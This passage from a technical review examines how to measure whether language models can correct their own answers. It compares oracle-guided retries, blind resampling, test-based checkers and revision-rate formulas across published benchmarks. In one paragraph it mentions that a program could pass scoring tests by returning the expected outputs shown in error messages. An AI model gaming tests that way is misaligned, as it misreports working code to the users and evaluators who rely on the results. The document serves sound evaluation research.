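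CorrectBench also lacks an equal-budget baseline, such as a vote over several independent answers. Its token and call counts would help build one, though some look doubtful. For example, it lists 1.0 calls per problem for CoVe, but the printed CoVe procedure has four prompts.

### Feedback taken from the marking scheme

Lee and colleagues distinguish self-refinement from guided refinement in RefineBench. Every problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks each answer against it. In self-refinement, the model gets no information about the result and decides whether to continue or stop. In guided refinement, it is shown the criteria that its last answer failed. Both allow up to five turns.

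Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4 percent. The turn limit was the same in both settings, so extra turns alone can't explain the larger gain with guidance.

Self-refinement here is intrinsic self-correction in the strict sense. It doesn't need pass@5 as a baseline because, with no oracle to pick out the best attempt, blind resampling wouldn't raise expected accuracy. Any reliable gain would therefore be informative, but there was hardly any.

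The guided score instead measures how well the model follows specific instructions, because the feedback consists of the scoring criteria, which Lee and colleagues mostly derived from reference answers. A useful comparison would be a first attempt with the whole checklist in the prompt. If that also scored close to 98 percent, the model would have needed the criteria but not the revision.

RefineBench includes a third setting that comes closer to separating self-correction from following feedback. The model sees only some of the criteria and has to work out the others. For example, if it sees five of ten criteria (a ratio of 0.5), improvement on the other five can't come from simply following the feedback. Researchers could use the same split in any test with a detailed marking scheme.

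### Comments, edits and dictated answers

Choi and colleagues use even richer feedback in their experiments. They propose that a user who spots an error should edit the model's answer directly, delete whatever depended on the error, and let the model continue from there. The usual approach is to write a comment and have the model produce a new answer.

To test this at scale, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini stand in for the user. It saw the correct answer, identified the first serious error and suggested a fix, and the software masked any direct statement of the answer. In a weaker version, the feedback pointed out the error without suggesting a fix. These are the results on 126 GPQA questions without answer options, after nine rounds:

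| Model | First answer | Comments with a fix | Edits with a fix | Comments without a fix | Edits without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.1% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Qwen gained 58.8 points from edits that included a fix but only 12.7 from edits that didn't. Most of its improvement therefore depended on help from a stronger model that had the answer key. Choi and colleagues call their measure cumulative accuracy, and their published accuracies never fall from one round to the next. This is consistent with counting a question as solved once any answer has been right, which would hide later changes from right to wrong.

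None of this undermines the comparison between comments and edits, because both had the same source of feedback, number of rounds and scoring. Choi and colleagues also describe their subject as collaboration with an expert, so they don't present the gains as self-correction.

However, GPT-5-mini also made the edits, so part of the improved answer was its work. In a control, Choi and colleagues showed Qwen the edited answer in an ordinary message. Qwen reached 61.1 percent, compared with 46.0 percent when given comments and 69.1 percent when continuing directly from the edit. For Gemma, the figures were 51.6, 27.0 and 53.2 percent. Most of the advantage on this test came from having the edited text rather than from continuing directly from it.

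Choi and colleagues use the term "oracle feedback" for a separate experiment on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the model fills a grid from written clues. A solver program compares the grid with the solution and lists wrong cells with their correct values, normally up to four per round. In the oracle condition it lists all of them, so a program that just copied the corrections would finish every puzzle in one round. Copying is also a strong baseline in the normal condition, where it would complete a five-by-five grid with 16 wrong cells in four rounds.

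The puzzle scores therefore measure whether models accept corrections, which is reasonable to test. Choi and colleagues distinguish this from self-correction by reporting three rates: how many correct cells the model kept, how many of the named cells it fixed, and how many other wrong cells it fixed by itself. With comments, models kept over 90 percent of their correct cells from one round to the next, but the share of unnamed errors they fixed eventually fell below 10 percent. This last rate is the closest of the three to self-correction, and the overall score would not have shown it.

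### Test results against three fresh runs

LongCLI-Bench has only 20 tasks, but a typical one involves more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes. An agent passes if its code meets the new requirements without breaking features that already worked. In the self-correction test, the agent gets three turns and sees the results of the scoring tests after each failed turn.

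Feng and colleagues also ran each agent three times independently and report pass@3. They don't set these figures beside the self-correction results, but together they provide a baseline with the same number of attempts:

| Agent's model | Average single run | Any of three fresh runs | Three turns with test results | One run with a human plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
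| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Test results helped one agent solve four more tasks than three fresh runs did, and helped the other solve six more. Extra time doesn't explain the gain. Three turns took GPT-5.3-Codex 26.7 minutes on average, while three single runs would have taken 26.4. Claude's three turns took 43.8 minutes, while three single runs would have taken 52.8.

These results also show why researchers should measure the baseline task by task. Putting the average pass rate of 15 percent into 1 − (1 − p)^3 gives an estimate of 38.6 percent for three fresh runs, almost the same as the 40 percent with feedback, which would suggest that seeing the test results barely helped. The measured figure for fresh runs was only 20 percent, because they tended to succeed on the same few tasks.

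Twenty tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the feedback loop solved every task that the fresh runs did, a sign test would give p-values of 0.125 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.031 for Claude. The agents in the feedback loop also seem to have kept working on their existing code, whereas each fresh run started over. Letting an agent continue without test results would separate the gain from feedback from the gain from keeping earlier work.

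Feng and colleagues report damage to existing features turn by turn, which is especially useful for long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks with all existing features intact fell from 95 percent after the second turn to 90 percent after the third. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it rose from 95 to 100 percent.

Their abstract calls the gains from self-correction marginal compared with human help, although the pass rate more than doubled for one agent and more than tripled for the other. A plan written by a person before the first turn did slightly better than three turns with test results, and took 10.7 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex and 15.4 for Claude. As with the robot arm, advice before the first attempt could replace much of the feedback after a failure. "Self-correction" is again used loosely, because the scoring tests found the faults, but the measurement is among the more informative ones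 here.

### Errors that the model didn't make

Tsui avoids retries. The experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer, including an error, and leaves out the end-of-message marker, so the model continues the text as if it had written it. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, the planted text is "The answer is 3", and the model can either stop there or correct it.

In a second condition, the same error appears in the user's message. Tsui compares the two with a measure called the blind spot:

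blind spot = 1 − (share of its own planted errors corrected / share of the user's errors corrected)

A model that corrects 80 percent of the errors in user messages and 20 percent of those in its own output has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5 percent.

The benchmark contains 286 very simple questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes made by an earlier model. The tested model gets no verdict and only one continuation, and the main experiments ran at temperature zero. Neither a stop rule nor lucky resampling can therefore inflate the score. Using identical errors in both conditions also controls for whether the model knows enough to fix them.

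The two conditions still differ in more than who wrote the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model can solve the problem from the beginning in a new reply, but when the error is in its own output, it has to interrupt an answer it has already started. The fresh start may therefore explain part of the blind spot.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A model would hardly ever write that 1 + 1 is 3, and the mistakes it does make are probably ones it would judge plausible. Tsui reasonably argues that a model unable to catch an obvious error won't catch a subtle one, but the size of the blind spot may be different for the model's real mistakes. The ratio also doesn't show the underlying rates. If a model corrects none of the user's errors, Tsui sets its blind spot to zero, the same value as for a model that corrects every error in both conditions.

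Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui concludes that the models could correct themselves but didn't, and suggests that their training examples contained too few corrections. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length didn't show the blind spot.

This is good evidence that a small prompt can make models reconsider, but not that they can tell when they should. Every answer in the benchmark starts out wrong, so a model that reconsidered everything would score very well, even if it abandoned many correct answers elsewhere. Adding "Wait" to an equal number of correct partial answers would measure how often models abandon them.

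## When is a success signal a fair part of the test?

Several of the benchmarks in the previous section let a grader decide which answers the model retries. One defense of this is that many users have a grader too. Someone working in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, finds out whether each proof holds and can ask for another if it doesn't. This user cares about the chance of getting a valid proof within a practical number of attempts, and a test without the checker would not reflect how they work.

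A success signal is a fair part of the test when it is also available in actual use. Lean's checker is the clearest case, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Researchers still have to guard against shortcuts, since a model could prove something weaker than the target statement. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a proof only if it leaves no step unproved and contains the target statement word for word. The guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which may not match the original mathematics. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people examined a sample of unsolved problems from an existing Lean dataset, more than 80 percent misstated the original problem.

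A plan validator uses a formal description of what each action requires and changes. It checks the plan step by step and rejects it if an action is impossible or the goal isn't reached. If the description leaves out locked doors, the validator will accept a plan that involves walking through a locked door.

Tests that a programmer writes before the code are also available when the system is in use, but they are weaker checks because they cover only some of the possible inputs.

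### A model that proposes and a verifier that judges

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a general framework, LLM-Modulo, on this division of labor. They argue that language models can't reliably make or check plans, but are useful for suggesting candidates. In LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, and the system returns a plan only if all the hard critics approve. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge qualities such as style. After a rejection, the model may get only "No, try again", one error, all the errors, or a suggested replacement for part of the plan.

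The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics, so a weak model makes the system fail more often but can't make it return a plan that a sound critic would reject. With VAL, a standard plan validator, the framework solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 percent in Logistics, another standard planning domain. In Mystery Blocksworld it solved only about 10 percent, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

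Someone who needs a working plan can accept the 82 percent as reported. It is weaker evidence that the model learned from VAL's criticism, since Stechly and colleagues reached 68 percent in the same domain with 15 blind samples. Kambhampati and colleagues credit the result to the combined system and, like the critics of self-correction, deny that models can improve plans by criticizing their own work.

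They also concede that a conventional planning program can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run on problems it can handle. The framework is meant for less strictly defined problems, such as planning a trip from a request in ordinary language. In the trip-planning test, the critics checked each plan against the traveler's budget and common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. The success rate rose to about six times the baseline within ten rounds, though the best earlier method had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Language models could write the code for many of these critics, but a critic's approval would then be only as reliable as that code.

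### Revising machine-checked proofs

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a family of open models for writing Lean proofs. Lin and colleagues report results both for independent proofs and for revision guided by Lean's error messages, so readers can compare the two. They used half of the reinforcement-learning examples to train the models to correct a failed proof.

Their main comparison gives the 32-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. It solved 88.1 percent with independent proofs and 90.4 percent when it could revise each failed proof twice. But 32 attempts with two revisions each can produce 96 proofs. Here are the results in order of the largest number of proofs allowed per problem:

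| Method | Proofs allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 88.1% |
| Independent proofs | 64 | 89.8% |
| 32 proofs, up to two revisions each | 96 | 90.4% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 90.5% |
| 32 proofs, up to five revisions each | 192 | 92.7% |
| Independent proofs | 256 | 91.0% |
| Independent proofs | 8,192 | 92.2% |

Interpolating between 64 and 128 independent proofs gives about 90.2 percent for 96. Most of the 2.3-point gain from two revisions therefore disappears when the number of attempts is matched, and the remaining gain is less than one problem.

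Five revisions did better, though Lin and colleagues also let the model read and write much longer texts in that experiment. The model solved about four more problems than it did with 256 independent proofs, and about one more than with 8,192. When they removed the error messages, performance fell significantly, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts. *Compile to Compress*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of revision, offers the explanation that Lean's messages often reveal the structure of a failure, such as an unproved goal, and that different proofs with the same message often need similar repairs.

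On PutnamBench, a set of more than 600 university competition problems, the model solved 43 problems with 32 initial proofs per problem and 57 after two revisions. With 184 initial proofs per problem, plus revisions, it solved 86. Lin and colleagues don't report results on this test for a larger sample of independent proofs without revisions, so the gain of 14 problems has no matched baseline.

Leang and colleagues tried to supply one with their own prover, which solved 88 problems with 1,024 independent proofs. They estimated compute by counting how much earlier text the model has to process for each new token. By that measure, the 1,024 fresh proofs took slightly less compute than Goedel's 184 proofs with revisions. But the fresh proofs used about 19.2 million generated tokens per problem, and the revised ones about 11.7 million. The provers also differ in ability, since with 32 independent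 proofs each, Leang and colleagues' model solved 48 problems and Goedel 43. The comparison shows that restarting can compete with revision, but not which would work better for the same model.

Leang and colleagues suggest that revision works well on small budgets but can carry an early logical error from one proof to the next. This would resemble the copying that held back small models when they repaired programs.

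### When users don't have the signal

None of this justifies using an answer key on GSM8K or HotpotQA, because a user who had the key wouldn't need to ask the question. A system that stops when its answer matches the key can't be deployed, so its score measures neither the model alone nor a product anyone could use.

Programming tests are harder to classify. A benchmark can fairly show the model the results of tests that a programmer would have while working. But if the same tests also decide the score, a program could pass by returning the expected output for the inputs shown in the error message. Gehring and colleagues avoided this by using public tests for feedback and hidden tests for scoring.

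The separation matters because visible tests can miss many faults, as they did in Jha's experiment, and a retry loop that relies on them will return the faulty programs as finished.

### A checker that accepts wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a loop stops at a program that passes the tests but is wrong. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and the much larger HumanEval+ tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

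Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on this benchmark makes a useful worked example. Of 100 problems, 58 are easy, with an 87 percent chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42 are hard, with a 13 percent chance. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On a hard problem, each attempt has these possible results:

- a correct program, accepted: 13 percent
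- a wrong program, accepted: 0.87 × 0.25 = 21.75 percent
- a wrong program, rejected: 65.25 percent

Only a rejection leads to another attempt. Repeating the calculation for both kinds of problem gives these averages:

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 21.0% |
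| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 23.9% |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 26.6% |
| 10 | 71.4 | 28.0 | 28.2% |

If the checker also supplied the score, success would appear to rise from 67 to 99 percent. True success rises from 56 to 71 percent, and the checker accepts more than twice as many wrong programs.

In every round, 3.6 percent of the programs the checker accepts on easy problems are wrong, compared with 62.6 percent on hard ones. Easy problems leave the loop early, as they did in the debugging curves, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems and are more often wrong, even though the checker doesn't get worse.

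Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile because it adds 8.5 correct programs and 6.1 wrong ones. The third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong, so the loop should stop after two. If a wrong program does more than about five times as much harm as a correct one does good, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. In experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues set this ratio of harm to good at four and found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even when computing was treated as free.

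Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a general formula for this kind of loop. For a single problem with independent attempts,

chance of returning a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, s is the chance that it is accepted at all, and N is the number of attempts. With enough attempts, the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. On the hard problems above, that limit is 0.13/0.3475, or 37 percent, while a perfect checker would eventually get all of them right.

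The formula also shows when a flawed checker is good enough. Compared with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, the loss over N attempts is at most N times the average rate at which wrong answers pass. If 1 percent of wrong answers pass, the loss over five attempts is at most 5 percentage points.

More attempts use up that margin. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies a pool of problems that share a budget averaging 16 attempts each. If a checker wrongly accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, a problem the model can never solve has a 56 percent chance of leaving the pool with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

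Models trained to score answers can be poor checkers. Bae replayed stored answers from Llama 3.1 8B to hard GPQA questions, allowing up to two attempts per question. A perfect checker would have let the model solve 23.3 percent of the questions. One learned checker, set to accept about 5 percent of wrong answers, accepted correct answers to 1.0 percent of the questions and wrong answers to 7.8 percent. At a stricter setting, it accepted correct answers to 0.5 percent and wrong answers to 1.6 percent.

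Adding more checks of the same kind may not help, because their errors can coincide. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines tests written by a model that has accepted a false premise about the task. Using 30 tests instead of 5 hardly changed how often they selected a wrong program when a correct one was available. Tests written before the code are therefore a fair signal only if they also reflect what the user wants.

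### What each repair round adds

Developers of programming tools have to decide how many retries to pay for. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured this in six setups that write code, write tests or translate programs between languages. They ran each with three low-cost models for up to ten repair rounds. The table gives the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous round, so a rise from 60 to 66 completed tasks counts as 10 percent:

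| Round | Basic chat loop | INTERVENOR | CASCADE | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
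| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four rounds provide most of the achievable gain. This is useful evidence for choosing a retry limit for similar tools, although they didn't repeat every run and stronger models may need fewer rounds.

The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show that the size of a gain is a poor measure of repair. The first round multiplied the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but added 4.6 percent when the prompt included them. Most of the larger gain probably came from telling the model what the tests required, which the first prompt could have done.

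The flattening curves don't show that the models were repairing their programs either, because blind resampling can also produce a flattening curve. On the earlier mix of 80 solvable problems and 20 impossible ones, it would gain 20, 3.3 and 0.6 percent in its first three retries. Kiecker and colleagues had no resampling baseline, but they set out to measure what further rounds add to existing tools, which doesn't require knowing why the rounds help.

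### Name the quantity, then choose the test

To measure how well a system works with a particular checker, a developer should give the system the checks that users will have and let it stop when its answer passes. The developer should then use a stricter check, which the system never sees, to determine which accepted answers are correct. The developer should report accepted answers that are wrong separately from problems the system gave up on, because users can see that a system has given up but may not notice a wrong answer.

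A researcher who wants to know whether the model can correct itself has to withhold the verdicts, let the model decide when to stop, and score its final answer.

Goedel-Prover-V2's score of 90.4 percent is a fair measure of a prover used with Lean, but not of how well the model would find its own mistakes in a proof written in ordinary English, where no Lean check would trigger another attempt.

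## Which baselines and metrics separate self-correction from guided search?

A rise in accuracy over several attempts can come from the extra attempts, the stopping rule, general advice, details about a particular failure, or the model's own judgment. Researchers can tell these apart by running several versions of the correction loop, called arms, with the same model on the same problems.

### Eight arms

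In most of the arms below, an oracle identifies the wrong answers and stops the loop once an answer is correct, so these arms measure guided search. Only the last arm tests intrinsic self-correction.

| Arm | What follows the first answer | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | Nothing | The model was already this accurate |
| Blind resampling | The software asks the original question again after a wrong answer | Extra attempts and the stop rule produced the gain |
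| Bare notice | The model sees its wrong answer and learns only that it is wrong | Knowing about the failure was enough |
| Feedback from another problem | The model sees its wrong answer with a message about a different failure | Any message of this kind would have helped |
| Real feedback | The model sees its wrong answer with the message about it | This is the method under test |
| Guidance from the start | The first prompt already contains the general advice, and wrong answers get blind resampling | The advice didn't depend on a failure |
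| Random elimination, for multiple choice | A program guesses among the remaining options | Ruling out options produced the gain |
| No oracle | The model reviews every answer, right or wrong, and decides whether to change it | The gain depended on the oracle |

Every arm should use the same first answers, except the arm that receives guidance from the start. The prompts should differ only in the part being tested. Aphale and Singh's original retry prompt mentioned a "repair plan" even in arms that had none, so they reran their main comparisons with neutral wording.

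Placebo arms also need careful controls. In his test of program repair, İşcan kept the failed program, the instruction, the layout and the number of bullet points the same, and replaced only the facts about failed tests with generic reminders. Software checked that no reminder contained a function name or a test value. If the placebo is instead feedback from another problem, the software should also reject any message that nearly matches the real feedback.

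The laboratory should write the guidance for the first prompt using separate development problems, so that the guidance contains nothing learned from test failures. It should also keep the rest of that prompt unchanged, which Aphale and Singh didn't do.

Random elimination, the guessing baseline from earlier, needs no model calls. For a question with n options,

accuracy after k retries = starting accuracy + (1 − starting accuracy) × k/(n − 1)

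In the control for the arm without an oracle, the model answers every question again without seeing its first answer. Tao and colleagues ran this control and also had people revise answers under the same conditions. The people's average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent, although nobody told them which answers were wrong, which shows that the test can detect a real gain from revision.

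### An example with 1,000 problems

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 500 right. The laboratory then allows up to two retries in the oracle arms and two rounds of review in the arm without an oracle. All the figures are invented:

| Arm | Right at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 500 | – |
| Blind resampling | 635 | 135 |
| Real feedback | 680 | 180 |
| No oracle | 510 | 10 |

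A paper that compared feedback with only a no-retry baseline would report a gain of 180 problems. Blind resampling, which also retries and stops at a success, gains 135 without feedback, so the feedback accounts for the remaining 45. The other oracle conditions would show whether those 45 required the details of each failure.

In the arm without an oracle, the model reviews all 1,000 answers. After two rounds, 440 of the 500 right answers are still right and 70 of the 500 wrong ones have become right, for a total of 510. The gain of 45 from feedback does not appear in this arm.

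The no-oracle arm could also have gone much better. If the model had kept 490 right answers and repaired 65 wrong ones, it would have finished with 555, which would be good evidence of self-correction. The results with an oracle don't determine which outcome occurs without one, so the laboratory has to run both arms.

### What feedback adds in each round

Let S(k) be the share of problems solved within k retries. The excess over blind resampling is

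excess(k) = S(k) with feedback − S(k) with blind resampling

Here k is the number of retries, so blind resampling with k retries corresponds to pass@(k + 1). In the example, suppose blind resampling solves 590 problems after one retry and feedback solves 615. The excess over blind resampling is then 2.5 percentage points after one retry and 4.5 after two. A laboratory should report this excess for every k, because a method that beats blind resampling after one retry can fall behind it after five.

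A single run of blind resampling is noisy. To reduce the noise, the laboratory can collect, say, 20 fresh attempts at each problem and apply Chen and colleagues' pass@k formula to the problems that the model failed at first. The fresh attempts must not include the model's first answers, which are already known to be wrong on these problems.

The same bank can show whether feedback becomes less useful in later rounds. As explained earlier, round success rates fall even under blind resampling, because the easier problems leave the loop first. Comparing the two arms' rates in a later round doesn't fully solve this, because by then they are working on different sets of unsolved problems. The laboratory should instead take the problems still unsolved in the feedback arm and calculate two rates on that set:

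- feedback rate = problems solved with feedback in this round / problems unsolved at its start
- fresh rate = average success rate of the banked attempts on the same unsolved problems

| Retry | Unsolved in the feedback arm | Solved with feedback | Expected from one fresh attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 115 (23%) | 90 (18%) |
| 2 | 385 | 65 (17%) | 42 (11%) |

The feedback rate falls from 23 to 17 percent. The fresh rate falls by about as much on the same problems, so the drop comes from the remaining problems being harder, not from fading ability. If the feedback rate had instead dropped below the fresh rate in the second round, the earlier failures in the prompt might have been making the model's new attempts worse.

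### What revision does without an oracle

Without an oracle, a laboratory needs the counts in all four cells of the before-and-after table. They give the repair and retention rates defined earlier, and also the net change:

net change = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / all problems

In the example, the repair rate is 70/500 = 14%, the retention rate is 440/500 = 88%, and the net change is (70 − 60)/1,000 = 1 percentage point.

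The starting accuracy determines how high the repair rate must be. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for a net gain, which in the terms used here is

repair rate > A/(1 − A) × (1 − retention rate)

where A is the starting accuracy. The multiplier A/(1 − A) is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. A model that starts at 95 percent and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

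Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to recover the four counts. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have repaired from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. When an oracle kept the right answers from changing, the score rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 must have repaired four wrong answers.

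A net change near zero can also mean either that a model left its answers alone or that its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. In one GSM8K test, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, had 533 right answers both before and after review, with none changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216 right answers because it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong.

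A large net gain needs checking too. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K. It corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones. But it started at only 17.4 percent, while the older Llama 3 8B started at around 70 percent in a test by Yang and colleagues. Some of Llama 3.1's first answers may have been unreadable or cut short, so the laboratory should also report how many answers the grading software couldn't read before and after revision.

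### How SCoRe measures changed answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes SCoRe, a method for training a model to revise its own answers. Training rewards correct answers, adds a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one, and penalizes the reverse. In the tests, the second prompt says only that there "might be an error", so the model has to decide whether to change anything.

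Kumar and colleagues report two measures of changed answers. The first, written Δ with a superscript i→c, is the share of all problems that go from incorrect to correct. The other, with the superscript c→i, is the share that go from correct to incorrect. Because both are shares of all problems, subtracting one from the other gives the net change directly. They can be converted to the rates used here:

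- repair rate = wrong-to-right share / (1 − starting accuracy)
- retention rate = 1 − right-to-wrong share / starting accuracy

The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | MATH, before training | MATH, with SCoRe | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, with SCoRe |
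|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Wrong to right, of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Right to wrong, of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Repair rate | 9.7% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 31.9% |
| Retention rate | 70.0% | 97.7% | 90.9% | 94.3% |

Revision lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after, an improvement of 15.6 points. Only 1.2 of those points came from correcting more wrong answers, and the other 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, correcting more wrong answers accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points of improvement.

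The choice of denominator can cause confusion. Kumar and colleagues write that training reduced the proportion of correct answers the model changes, from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, but those figures are percentages of all problems. The model changed 30.0 percent of its correct answers before training and 2.3 percent after.

SCoRe's gains are real evidence of intrinsic self-correction. Its percentages imply 29 repaired answers and 7 spoiled ones on the 500 MATH problems, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003 in a sign test. However, the same kind of training can improve first answers too. A model trained only to get a single answer right scored 61.8 percent on its first attempt at MATH, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final 64.4 percent. That 2.6-point gap is a fairer measure of the practical benefit than the 4.4-point gain between SCoRe's own first and second answers.

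Kumar and colleagues also compared revising answers with generating the same total number of independent ones, choosing the final answer by majority vote instead of an oracle. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points.

### Predicting later rounds from one

A laboratory can use the repair and retention rates from one round to predict what further rounds would do. Yang and colleagues worked out the mathematics in their 2025 paper, whose limit appeared earlier. Let A₀ be the starting accuracy, Aₜ the accuracy after t rounds, R the retention rate and F the repair rate. The two-rate formula, applied to each round, gives

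Aₜ = R × Aₜ₋₁ + F × (1 − Aₜ₋₁) = F + (R − F) × Aₜ₋₁

Accuracy stops changing at a value L that satisfies L = F + (R − F) × L, which gives

L = F / (1 − R + F)

Subtracting the equation for L from the one for Aₜ shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor:

Aₜ − L = (R − F) × (Aₜ₋₁ − L)

After t rounds, therefore,

Aₜ = L + (R − F)ᵗ × (A₀ − L)

If R − F is between 0 and 1, accuracy moves steadily toward L, and it moves faster when R − F is smaller.

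Suppose that in the first round of the 1,000-problem example, the model kept 465 right answers and repaired 40 wrong ones. R is then 0.93 and F is 0.08. The formula predicts 505 right answers after one round, 509 after two (close to the example's invented result of 510) and about 533 in the long run.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight sets of questions. In each of five rounds, they only showed the model its latest answer and asked the question again. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. The researchers also chose the first answers so that starting accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. On the three tests for which they show results, Llama 3 8B reached about the same final accuracy from every starting point, as the theory predicts.

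The derivation assumes that only the latest answer affects the next one, which is false when the prompt includes all earlier answers. The formula for a whole test also assumes that the two rates stay constant, but differences in difficulty can make them vary, as they did for blind resampling.

For example, suppose a model starts with 500 right answers out of 1,000 and never loses a right one. In each round, it has a 40 percent chance of repairing each of 250 wrong answers and no chance of repairing the other 250. It repairs 100 of the 500 wrong answers in the first round, so its measured repair rate is 20 percent and its retention rate is 100 percent. From these rates, the formula predicts 680 right answers after two rounds, close to the true average of 660. But it predicts that the model will eventually get all 1,000 right, when the true limit is 750. The formula is safer for predicting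 the next round or two than for estimating how far self-correction could go.

### Running and analyzing the experiment

Retries of the same prompt need a temperature above zero. In preparing the experiments for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma found that the model returned an identical program every time at temperature zero. All retries in the final experiments used a temperature of 0.8. The temperature should be one the laboratory would choose for actual use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against changing it just to reduce noise.

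The laboratory should choose the main value of k and the comparisons it will test before seeing any results. It doesn't need a separate run for each k, since one run of eight retries shows how many problems were solved after each retry. Prompts also need to be final before the test begins. Huang and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that searching for a correction prompt that raises a benchmark score brings in outside feedback, because the search relies on the correct answers.

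If the loop uses tests or another checker, the score should come from a separate set of hidden tests, as in the experiments by Gehring and colleagues.

Every arm answers the same problems, so the analysis should compare the arms problem by problem. In the example, suppose that among the 500 initial failures, both feedback and blind resampling solve 80, only feedback solves 100, only resampling solves 55 and neither solves the rest. The excess of 45 is the difference between 100 and 55. A sign test on those two numbers (an exact McNemar test) gives a p-value of about 0.0004, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the excess runs from about 21 to 69 problems. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of problems would widen the interval to about 3 to 87.

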